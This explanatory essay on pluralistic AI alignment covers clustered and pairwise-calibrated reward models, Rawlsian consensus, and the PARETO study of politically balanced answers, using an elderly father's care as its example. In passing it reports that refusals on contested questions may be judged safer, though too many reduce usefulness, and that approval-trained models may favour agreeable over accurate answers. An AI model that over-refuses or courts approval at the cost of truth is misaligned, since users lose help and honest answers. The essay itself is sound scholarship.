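They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, sorting the five annotators who had made the most comparisons into two clusters. With Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, the clustered reward models predicted the annotators' choices better than a single shared one, and the difference was statistically significant. But this was an easy case, because each annotator supplied 5,373 comparisons for training, far more than an ordinary user would. Disagreements about how to summarise a post may also be unlike disagreements about what children owe their parents.

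Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, clustered 21 annotators from the same data into two groups. They learned a list of 16 numbers to represent each annotator's preferences, grouped annotators with similar lists, and trained a reward model for each group. The two models ranked 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.1% for one shared model and 50% for guessing. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary and report no significance test.

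All three models performed close to chance, so the result is weak evidence for clustering. The apparent similarities between annotators may also be partly due to chance. When the researchers used lists of eight numbers, the most similar pair they mention scored 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 21 random lists of that length, about one pair would be at least that similar.

In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) gave 17 language models profiles of Reddit communities and asked which of about four replies each community would prefer. The best model was right 40% of the time. Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers, and models did better with a community's raw conversations than with a summary of its values. The study tested single models reading a description of each community, not models trained separately for each one, and they date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may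 do better. Still, the lower accuracy for small communities suggests a problem for separate models too, because the small groups that lose most under a shared model also have the least data for training their own.

### Matching the split without finding the groups

Clustering needs a record of who made each comparison and assumes that people's preferences carry over from one topic to another. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) avoid both by learning a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. They require only that the set as a whole reproduces how people split on each pair of answers.

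For a prompt and two answers y and y′, let p be the share of people who prefer y, and let q be the total weight of the reward functions that score y higher. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (q − p)² ≤ ε

where the average covers the prompts the model receives and pairs of answers from the starting model. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points between q and p.

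Two reward functions are enough to represent the 100 users. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the care home first, paid help second and the spare room third. The other has a weight of 0.4 and reverses that order. For every pair, the weights match the 60–40 split among users, so ε is 0. A single reward function has to put its whole weight on one side of each pair. The best one is wrong by 0.4 on every pair, which gives an ε of 0.16.

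Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows no faster than 1/ε, however large the population is. A small random sample can represent a large population, as in an opinion poll. Suppose a developer could pick k people at random and give each person's reward function a weight of 1/k. For any pair, the expected squared gap between this sample and the population is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some sample must do at least as well as the average, so 25 functions are enough for an ε of 0.01. This argument shows that a good small set exists, but it doesn't help anyone find one, because nobody can look up a person's complete reward function.

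Finding a perfect set is hard even with one prompt, a fixed list of answers and exact knowledge of how people split on every pair. In this case, a perfect set exists whose size is at most roughly the square of the number of answers. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find one in time polynomial in the number of answers unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

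The hard part is working out which splits are possible. Suppose a survey reports that 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. These figures are impossible if everyone has a consistent ranking. Each ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so the shares can add up to at most 200%, but these add up to 210%. This is easy to check for three answers, but the number of such conditions grows very quickly as the list gets longer. A fast method for finding perfect sets could also be used to work out quickly which splits are possible, and computer scientists have good reason to think no such method exists.

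In practice, Halpern and colleagues use an approximation. They fit one reward model to the recorded splits, fit the next to the remaining errors, readjust all the weights and repeat. They built sets of eight reward models from Llama 3 8B on four datasets, three with human judgements and one with scores from other models. On new prompts, two to four reward models matched the splits better than any single reward function could, and the gains tapered off at about six. The models in each set ranked answers in clearly different ways, though their rankings were most alike on the Reddit summaries, where annotators agreed most.

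The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it should, because it treats the single function as predicting either 100% or 0% for every pair. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts probabilities, and the one fitted to the 100 users was off by only three points. But such a model produces only one policy, which can't recommend the care home to one group and the spare room to the other, whereas a calibrated set provides a policy for each of its functions.

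### Why the true groups stay hidden

Those functions may not belong to any real group, however. Imagine two populations, each divided into equal halves:

| Population | One half's ranking | The other half's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | Care home, spare room, paid help | Paid help, spare room, care home |
| Second | Spare room, care home, paid help | Paid help, care home, spare room |

In both populations, people split 50–50 on every pair, so anonymous comparisons from the two would look the same, however many a developer collected. But the spare room is the favourite of half the people in the second population and of nobody in the first. Two reward functions that describe the first population exactly would also be perfectly calibrated for the second, but neither resulting model would recommend the spare room to the people who want it.

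Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many populations can produce the same splits, so they look for any calibrated set and do not try to recover the true groups. They also note that pairwise comparisons can't be used to determine how many people would rank each answer first on a longer list.

A developer could tell these two populations apart by linking two comparisons to the same person. In the first population, everyone who prefers the spare room to the care home likes paid help even more. In the second, everyone with that preference likes the spare room best. Giving each annotator a code, even without a name, therefore preserves information that no number of unlinked comparisons can replace.

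### Keeping the set small and removing outliers

Halpern and colleagues keep the set small partly because fewer models need less computation, storage and data. They also have an ethical concern that tailoring models closely to individuals could reinforce people's biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation. With a small set, however, a small group may have no function that represents it, so the size of the set partly determines which groups are served.

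They also want developers to be able to remove outliers, meaning functions that might approve of behaviour most annotators would strongly reject. They score each function by how often it disagrees with a randomly drawn annotator about a randomly drawn pair, and compare this with the lowest possible score. In the 100-user example, the function for the 40 disagrees 60% of the time and the best possible function disagrees 40% of the time. The difference is too small to make the function for the 40 an outlier.

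Halpern and colleagues prove a limit on how much removing outliers can damage calibration, but the limit is loose. Suppose the best possible function disagrees with annotators 10% of the time, and the set's typical gap is one percentage point. If a developer counts a function as an outlier when it disagrees more than 67% of the time, the theorem limits outliers to 20% of the weight. Removing them could raise the typical gap to 21 points. The actual damage may be much smaller, but a developer would have to measure it. Removing a function also means deciding that a view is too unusual to have a model, which is a moral judgment even when a formula identifies the function.

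### Choosing which model answers

Once a developer has several models, the daughter still has to reach one of them. She could pick a model herself. The system could assign her to one, as Park and colleagues do using people's recorded choices. Or it could draw a model at random according to the weights, which is one of the uses that Halpern and colleagues suggest. The results for the 100 users would be:

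| Method | Users who get their favourite answer | Total value | Neutrality it can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| User picks | 100 | 100 | Aim and effect, with a disputed claim to procedure |
| System assigns 95% of the 60 and 75% of the 40 correctly | 87 | 87 | Aim |
| Random draw by weight | 52 on average | 52 on average | Procedure and aim |

Letting users pick their model comes closest to Nozick's framework. The developer doesn't need an opinion about care homes, so the aim is neutral. The effect is also neutral if the models are equally good, but a small group's model may be worse because it was trained on less data. The case for a neutral procedure rests on Bader's point that everyone's wishes can be fulfilled together only if each person's wishes are about their own community. This reason doesn't rank one way of life above another, but it won't persuade people who think duty to a parent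 is not a matter of choice.

With assignment, people don't have to choose for themselves, which may help someone who would struggle to describe her own outlook. The aim can still be neutral, because the system is only meant to predict each person's preferences. The procedure is harder to defend because it bases advice on past choices, and the daughter may want to act differently from people who resemble her.

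Mistakes may also be more common in one group than another. At the accuracy shown in the table, 5% of the larger group and 25% of the smaller one get advice meant for other people, and they may never find out. New users are the hardest to assign to a group because they have no recorded choices. Park and colleagues propose keeping the shared features fixed and learning only a new user's own weights, which requires fewer comparisons but still some.

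A random draw treats every recorded preference alike, so it is arguably the most neutral procedure. Its effects are still unequal, because the 60 get their favourite answer 60% of the time and the 40 get theirs 40% of the time. It is also a poor choice for these users, because always recommending paid help would give the 60 the same average value, 0.6, and raise the 40's average from 0.4 to 0.7. Random draws make more sense when one person sees many outputs, such as ideas for a story, because no single draw matters much.

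Halpern and colleagues doubt that a model should mirror the population's views on highly contested questions. They think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer. But they warn that refusing too often makes a system less useful, and that framing can still slant an answer that looks neutral.

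## Answers that opposed groups can all accept

The arrangements described so far try to give people the answers they prefer, or something close. Another view of fairness starts from the reasons people can give each other. A patient who waits longer for an operation because someone else is sicker doesn't get what she wants, but she can accept the rule that put her second. If the hospital put the surgeon's friends first, she could rightly complain, because nobody could justify that rule to her.

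Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a choice most users prefer may not be justifiable to everyone it affects. If most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories, adding up their preferences favours building it. But the writers whose work it copies could reasonably object, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest they might deserve a veto. Rules that combine users' preferences similarly leave out the father, who isn't the one asking for advice but has to live with whatever his daughter decides. If fairness depends on justification, the reasons behind the advice have to be ones he could accept too.

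### Overlapping consensus and public reason

Rawls's later philosophy is the main source of this view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes *Political Liberalism* (1993) as his attempt to deal with "reasonable pluralism", the effectively permanent variety of religions and philosophies in modern societies. Rawls looked for principles of justice that people could share while disagreeing about almost everything else.

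In an overlapping consensus, people accept the same principles for their own reasons and don't have to accept each other's. A Muslim, a utilitarian and a follower of Kant can all agree that nobody may leave an old man without food. The Muslim may believe that God forbids it, the utilitarian that it causes suffering, and the follower of Kant that it violates the man's dignity.

Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, contrasts an overlapping consensus, which each side accepts for its own moral reasons, with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that rests only on each side's interests. He thought such a truce could not be stable because it depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". Suppose two groups put up with a shared model's advice on family duty only because neither includes enough of the company's customers to make it change the advice. The arrangement ends when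 one group grows large enough to force a change. If both groups had their own moral reasons to accept the arrangement, the larger one would still have those reasons after gaining that power.

Public reason concerns the arguments people use when they impose rules on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes one version, in which people should support only rules they sincerely believe they can justify by shared values such as freedom and equality, without relying on religious arguments or other views that reasonable people dispute. In Rawls's *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, this duty applies to judges, legislators, chief executives and candidates for office when they take fundamental political positions. Rawls wanted full and open discussion elsewhere, so a priest may preach that children must take in their parents.

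It is unclear which side of this line an AI model belongs on. A council that uses one to decide who gets a subsidised care place is exercising public power. When the daughter asks a model for private advice, its role is closer to the priest's, and people don't expect a priest to avoid controversial reasons. But unlike a priest, the model advises millions of families at once, which may be a reason to hold it to a stricter standard.

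### From principles of justice to principles for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applied Rawls's approach to AI. Gabriel argues that the task is not to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even someone who had found it could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. A developer who uses a moral parliament to reach a decision still faces this problem, because they have to justify the result to people with different credences.

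Gabriel looks first for principles that already have worldwide support, and considers human rights the best candidates. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have proved a good way to limit harm. But the rights with the widest support are mostly rights not to be harmed. They would stop a model from helping a family lock the father in his room, but would not settle where he should live. Rights to goods such as care would give more guidance, but fewer people agree on them.

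Gabriel cites a review of 84 published documents on AI ethics. The review found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but disagreement about what these words meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus might be premature.

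Gabriel's next proposal uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe, would rule out actions that benefit nobody, and might give priority to the worst off, depending on how they feel about risk. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device to argue for adding up everyone's welfare with equal weights, because someone with an equal chance of being anybody does best on average that way. Harsanyi's chooser and a very cautious one would both pick paid help for the 100 users. If the 101st user, who gets nothing from paid help, joined the group, Harsanyi's chooser would still pick it, but the very cautious one would pick the fourth arrangement, which gives everybody a little.

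*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* points out that the public can evaluate a stated principle more easily than a large training dataset of individual choices. However, a principle that everyone accepts may not decide a particular case. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on studies of preference labelling in which the principles conflicted or favoured neither answer in a substantial share of comparisons. For example, "Respect older people" could equally support taking the father in or letting him choose a care home against his daughter's wishes, so both groups could accept the principle and still disagree about what to do.

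Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that developers should align AI with principles that come from fair processes. They criticise the common aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless" because it gives too little guidance when a system affects several parties and ignores the need to justify the system's behaviour to them. They argue that fair processes can produce a complete set of principles that responds to differences in context. Their approach would also explain why the father has a claim even though he never used the model. But unlike a committee, which can meet again when a hard case comes up, the model has to interpret the principles while the daughter waits, so Razeghi's problem recurs with every answer.

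How much justification an AI system needs may also depend on where it operates. In a 2022 essay, Gabriel argues that systems must meet a standard of public justification when they form part of society's basic institutions. This standard applies more clearly to a system used for the council's care places than to one used in the conversation at the kitchen table.

### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose seeking agreement on what makes a good assistant, a narrower question than what is just. They observe that annotators who compare two answers are usually judging which one better meets a standard for that kind of answer, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than reporting what they want in their own lives. People who disagree about what children owe their parents may still agree on these standards, much as patients of different religions agree on what makes a good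 pharmacist.

On their account, a good assistant does not assume that it knows a person's values. It admits that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. It lets people's values change without manipulating them, and it respects the interests of others. This assistant would help the daughter look after her father at home if she said she wanted to, but it might refuse if she asked it to hide his savings from him.

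Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate such norms for each role that AI plays. They think this is more realistic than building one system to maximise everyone's combined preferences, because negotiation doesn't require any company or government to be unusually benevolent. The parties also need to agree only on a limited set of requirements, not on a single scale for ranking every outcome.

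Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer two ways to proceed when negotiations fail. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can run its own with little loss. Otherwise, developers can use norms that the parties *would* agree to. The history of political thought gives some reason to be wary of this second option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, theorists turned from actual to hypothetical consent partly to legitimise uses of power that go against what people actually want. A company could likewise respond to complaints from the 40 users by saying that reasonable users would accept its norms. It would help to know what opposed groups accept when asked.

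### Maximum equal approval

For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues asked Americans on opposite sides of political issues to rate the same AI answers, and collected the ratings in a dataset called PARETO. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which helped fund the work, had earlier explained why expert judgment might not be enough. According to its post *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), computer scientists usually want arguments that lead to true beliefs, while political theorists also ask who controls the evidence, the framing and the list of participants. Having both sides rate the answers gives each some of that control.

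Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' average approval of answer y to question x. The *maximum equal approval* answer comes from the Pareto frontier, where one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls:

y\* = the answer on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

The restriction to the frontier is needed because an answer that both sides hate equally also has a gap of zero. If the values that the 100 users placed on the three arrangements were approval scores, all three would be on the frontier, with gaps of 1 for the care home, 1 for the spare room and 0.1 for paid help. Paid help would win because its gap is the smallest. Group size doesn't affect the result, so paid help would also win with 95 users on one side and 5 on the other.

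If the frontier is continuous and each side has some answers that it likes better than the other side does, exactly one point on the frontier gives both sides equal approval, and the worst-off rule picks that same point. With a short list of answers, the two rules can differ. Suppose a fourth answer scored 0.62 with the 60 and 0.55 with the 40. The equal-approval rule would choose it over paid help because its gap is only 0.07, even though the 60 would gain 0.02 and the 40 would lose 0.15. The worst-off rule would keep paid help. Stray and colleagues also tried the worst-off rule and a rule based on ratios, and found that the choice of rule made little difference to their results.

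The researchers picked 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, including abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue, they used a question from an established survey to divide people into two sides. They also collected ten questions per issue from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted, and lightly edited them. They generated eight answers of about 150 words to each of the 200 questions, 1,600 in total. Five were default answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, arguing for each side separately and then condensing the two arguments into a balanced answer that gave them equal space and took no position.

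The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated their agreement with seven statements about it, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counted as 0, a neutral rating as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues with maximum equal approval |
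|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval was, on average, less than 10% lower for a balanced answer than for one that argued their own side. When they were asked whether the answer was fair, the drop was at most 2%. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

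These scores are respectable, but "high approval" overstates them. A score of 0.60 is closer to neutral than to agreement, and even the balanced answers averaged slightly below agreement. Also, the definition applies to individual questions, but the winners are kinds of answer on each issue. Only about 19 people rated each answer, too few to find the best reply to a particular question.

The default answers of four of the five models were more popular with liberals than with conservatives, and GPT's had the largest gap. On a few issues, such as school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most of the models' default answers were more popular with conservatives. Grok's average gap was as small as that of the balanced answers, but this was because its liberal leanings on some issues, including abortion, cancelled out its conservative leanings on others, including deportation. A company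 that reported only the average gap could therefore make an erratic model look neutral. Grok's answers reached the frontier on only one issue in twenty.

A difference in approval doesn't show that an answer is biased, since one side may dislike an accurate statement. But much of the difference for GPT seems to have been avoidable, because its balanced answers raised conservatives' approval by 0.08 and lowered liberals' by 0.03 compared with its default answers.

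### Whether contested questions need separate models

For explanations of political issues, the PARETO results weaken one argument for building a model for each side, which is that opposed groups would find every shared answer unacceptable. Compared with a balanced answer, one that took a person's side raised approval by only about 0.06 on average, while one that took the opposite side lowered it by about 0.21. A system that guessed people's sides would have to be right about 78% of the time just to match the balanced answer's average approval.

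Guessing a person's view on an issue from their general politics would often fail. Most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty fitted the liberal–conservative division especially poorly. A conservative model and a liberal model would therefore give many of their own users answers opposed to their views.

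Balanced answers did worse than average on some topics. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. People also rated answers lower when the question was emotionally or politically charged, and a shared answer probably matters most on those questions.

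The study covers only paid online participants in the United States and issues that the researchers could divide into two sides. The researchers put people who would allow abortion in most cases on the same side as people who would allow it in all cases. Participants read replies to other people's questions, once each. Those who approved of an answer were more likely to say they would use the AI again, but the researchers did not observe whether they did.

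The daughter's question also differs from a policy question because she has to act after reading the answer, which limits how far the study's results apply. Both groups might approve of a fair account of two views about family duty. But if she asks an AI agent to arrange her father's care, the agent must either book the room or not, and the results don't show whether opposed groups would accept the same action.

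### Who counts as reasonable

Rawls sought principles that reasonable citizens could accept. Critics object that this makes agreement too easy, because a theorist can call anyone who refuses the terms unreasonable. A group that wants the law to enforce its religion is then outside the consensus by definition. In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls denied that a dominant group had tailored his conception of justice to get the results it wanted, and held that the conception presupposed no particular religion or philosophy. That may be true of the principles, but it won't satisfy people whose religion requires them to reject separating politics from faith.

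The opposite problem arises if "reasonable" includes nearly everyone. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* argues that free reasoning leads people to disagree about most political questions too, leaving only a few abstract points of agreement. Citizens must then rely on their own doctrines to justify laws to each other. A developer must likewise choose between a consensus that leaves out many users and one too limited to help the daughter.

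Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which positions an answer includes by counting people instead of judging their views. If there are n people and the answer has room for k positions, proportionally representative clustering guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group of at least n/k people. Among the 100 users, an answer with room for two positions guarantees a place only to groups of 50 or more, so the 40 could be left out. With room for three, the threshold falls to 34 and the 40 are guaranteed a place. Because the method doesn't consider whether a view is plausible, it may leave out a small group with a good argument and include a large group with a terrible one. Stray and colleagues would still exclude some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence.

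Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, warn that a fair negotiation may endorse bad values if the parties hold them. Where most people regard bribery as normal, for example, the parties might agree that an assistant should help families bribe their way into a good care home. Kazeev and Phan want minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no group can negotiate away, with room for different values beyond them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that families too poor to pay bribes would reasonably reject the norm. That reply works if the negotiation includes those families or somebody who takes their side.

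### When equal treatment misleads

Giving each side the same space can make a weak case look strong. If the father needs two people to lift him at night and his daughter lives alone, equally long paragraphs in favour of the spare room and the care home would mislead her. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values partly to avoid this problem, but acknowledge that facts and values are hard to separate.

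Stray and colleagues expect people on each side to mark an answer down if it presents their own case weakly or the other side's case deceptively. But people tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, and Stray and colleagues accept that a stronger argument for one side may make an answer seem less fair to the other. A model trained for equal approval might then score higher by weakening the better argument. Kazeev and Phan add that people reward agreement more reliably than correction, so approval is a poor test of truth. Stray and colleagues hope factual answers will win out, but say this still needs testing.

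Equal approval may also be unfair when one side has more power, because treating unequal groups alike can preserve the inequality. Stray and colleagues answer that the less powerful side is often the smaller one, which gains when both sides count equally. They add that people dispute who has the power, and that favouring one side would drive the other away. The point about size holds for many minorities but not for every less powerful group. Low-paid workers, for example, outnumber their employers, so equal approval would give them less influence than counting each person equally.

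Some people reject balance itself. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Stray and colleagues attribute the large losses on issues such as abortion to this attitude, since the answers gave both sides the same space. The attitude was uncommon overall, and participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of the balanced answers they read, compared with 14% of the one-sided ones. But people who believe that abortion is killing, or that leaving a father in a care home is abandonment, think it is a mistake even to present the alternative respectfully.

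Under Rawls's approach, a developer can tell such people that an answer they dislike can still be fair to them if they could accept the reasons for giving it. Approval ratings can't establish whether they could accept those reasons. Stray and colleagues see a place for AI systems that openly take a side. A family that believes in the duty to take parents in could use an assistant that follows this belief in its answers, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have no objection as long as the effects on other people were small. But the father may be the person most affected, and he may not share the belief.

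## The objection that every arrangement hides a default

A developer who builds an assistant for families who believe in taking in their parents has to define that group. The developer might use religion, nationality, a questionnaire or the answers people have preferred in the past, and each method picks out different families. A daughter who wants her father to live with her out of affection, but thinks nobody has a duty to take in a parent, would belong to the group under some methods but not others.

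Critics object that someone must decide what counts as a group before a developer can test fairness by checking whether each group gets good answers. The results don't separately measure people whose views cut across the groups, so the system can treat every group equally and still serve these people badly without anyone noticing. The objection also applies to other arrangements, since someone must also choose the theories in a moral parliament, or the two sides in a search for answers that both accept. The objection is easiest to examine in a design with separate models, which requires the most decisions.

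### What a developer decides before any group has a model

Someone has to choose whose preferences to collect. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, in which a narrow or unexplained choice of respondents can bias everything built on it. It recommends defining the target population first and setting quotas. The dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is broader than most. It contains the choices of 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, all hired through a data-labelling platform. But no algorithm can find a group of Nigerian families in it, and people who label data for money may differ from their neighbours.

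The prompts determine which disagreements can show up. If none of them concerned old age, people who would house an elderly relative in the spare room and people who would choose a care home might look like one group.

Next, the developer has to turn each person's answers into something an algorithm can compare. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, trained separate models, one for each cluster of annotators, to judge whether tweets were sexist. They described each annotator with three numbers: how often the person called a tweet sexist, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly their labels split between yes and no. Someone who says yes to 20% of tweets gets the same evenness score as someone who says yes to 80%, so it is mainly the first number that shows which way a person leans.

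When the researchers left that number out and clustered again, the English-speaking annotators fell into groups fairly similar to the original ones. The overlap was 0.711 on an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance. For the Spanish-speaking annotators it was 0.142, so dropping one of the three numbers produced almost entirely different groups.

Choosing the number of clusters is another judgment. For the Spanish data, two clusters scored best on a standard measure of how compact and distinct clusters are, but Mohammadi and colleagues used three because two would have grouped people who called 7% of tweets sexist with people who called 89% sexist. That is a good reason, but it depends on a view about which differences matter. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead sets the number of clusters equal to the smallest number of labels that any item received.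 If one item has only three labels, there can be only three clusters, however many outlooks the annotators have.

Assigning people to clusters also decides whose answers represent the group. In the sexism study, six annotators labelled each tweet, and a cluster's label for a tweet came from whichever of those six belonged to it. The English cluster that said yes least often had 75 members, but on three quarters of the test tweets for which it had a label, that label came from one person.

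Some people are left out of every cluster. Pairwise calibration lets a developer remove reward functions that disagree too often with the others, and most studies discard annotators who seem careless. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving an answer the same rating on every quality. Most of these people probably were careless, but the last test would also exclude someone who sincerely felt neutral about everything.

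The groups' models usually all start from the same base model, which has its own leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, Llama-based models tended to rank words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher.

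Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both bases on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stayed open. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to close most of it, and a pair of models that other researchers had trained by a different method still showed a large gap after more than 630,000. The tests used single words rather than advice about fathers, but the contrast between family and individual achievement is close to the difference between the two answers to the daughter. A developer who picks a base model for its size or licence may be biasing every group's model in the same direction.

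A model trained only on one group's preferences may still not resemble that group. In the sexism study, one English cluster called 21.5% of tweets sexist and another called 63.5% sexist. After training on the tweets where the clusters disagreed, their models labelled 1.5% and 95.3% sexist. The models had exaggerated the differences between the clusters. Adding tweets on which the clusters agreed brought the figures back to 22.8% and 55.0%. Separate models therefore need some shared training data, and the developer decides how much.

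### Ten people and two topics

Suppose a developer has 100 annotators and can afford two models. Topic X is where an old parent should live, and topic Y is whether the family should tell a parent that he is dying. The 45 people in Group 1 would take the parent in and not tell him. The 45 in Group 2 would choose a care home and tell him. The other ten people would take him in and tell him. Each annotator answers 100 prompts, always according to their own view.

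| Training prompts | Ten agree with group 1 | Ten agree with group 2 | Where the ten go | Badly served on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 on X, 30 on Y | 70 times | 30 times | Group 1 | Y |
| 50 on X, 50 on Y | 50 times | 50 times | Depends on the algorithm's starting point | X or Y |
| 30 on X, 70 on Y | 30 times | 70 times | Group 2 | X |

The ten move because someone wrote more prompts about one topic than the other, not because anyone changed their mind between the rows. Those prompts may simply have been easier to write.

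With the first mix, the ten join a cluster of 55 people, and the other 45 would keep the news from the father. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equal chances and the developer trains at the middle strength used earlier, with β at 5. The cluster's model then advises telling him less than once in 1,800 answers. In the whole group, though, the ten are in the majority on both topics, since 55 people would take the father in and 55 would tell him he is dying. A single shared model trained the same way would therefore give the ten the answer they want about 73% of the time on each topic.

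The developer might never notice, because averaged over all 100 people and all 100 prompts, the two separate models would favour the answer each person chose 97% of the time. The ten may also ask about different things from the ones the developer tested. If eight in ten of their questions concern telling the father the truth, the system will fail them in most of their conversations. A third model would solve their problem, so limiting the number to two is also a decision about whether to serve them.

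### How much the technical choices matter

Ali and colleagues measured what happens when a developer changes some of these decisions. Their 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, each rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. All the prompts were about gender. One model without safety training wrote every answer, and it was sometimes told to answer as, for example, a Republican voter or an empathetic person.

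Participants gave differing ratings in about 85% of cases, and some of the differences were related to gender, politics and race. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The group comparisons come from a regression for ordered ratings, which normally measures changes in the odds of a higher rating rather than in the average score.

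The researchers then trained a separate model on each group's ratings and repeated this with seven base models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity on the study's scale than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar.

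Changing how the developer handles disagreement had a larger effect on toxicity.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The gap between the two methods, 0.084, is more than twice the gap between using women's ratings and using men's. Yet people outside the company would be far more likely to ask whether it had consulted women than how it dealt with split ratings.

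Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that training should preserve. Their figures suggest a narrower conclusion, because averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them all, even though averaging, like majority voting, hides who disagreed with whom. Unlike majority voting, averaging still reflects how far the minority's ratings are from the majority's. The study also found five-point ratings about 22% more effective than yes-or-no ones, but the yes-or-no version dropped every neutral rating, so the two versions differed in their data as well as their scale.

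The scoring also has a default. GPT-4o-mini judged how toxic and emotionally aware the trained models were, after its judgments had agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. The finding that a model trained on liberals' ratings is more emotionally aware therefore depends on one judge's standard, even though the same study found that standards differ with people's politics and ethnicity.

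The two research teams also define groups differently. Ali and colleagues grouped people by gender, politics and ethnicity. Mohammadi and colleagues checked whether gender, age, ethnicity, education or country predicted their English annotators' clusters, found no significant link, and grouped people only by the labels they gave. Both approaches can be reasonable, because men and women can differ on average even when most disagreement is within each gender. Agreement about toxicity within Ali and colleagues' groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

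### Why some philosophers think neutrality is impossible

A critic can go further and argue that no set of decisions would be neutral, however carefully a developer made them. The best-known argument is in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010) explains and defends it. For Raz, being neutral means helping or hindering rivals equally, for reasons that depend on the effect being equal.

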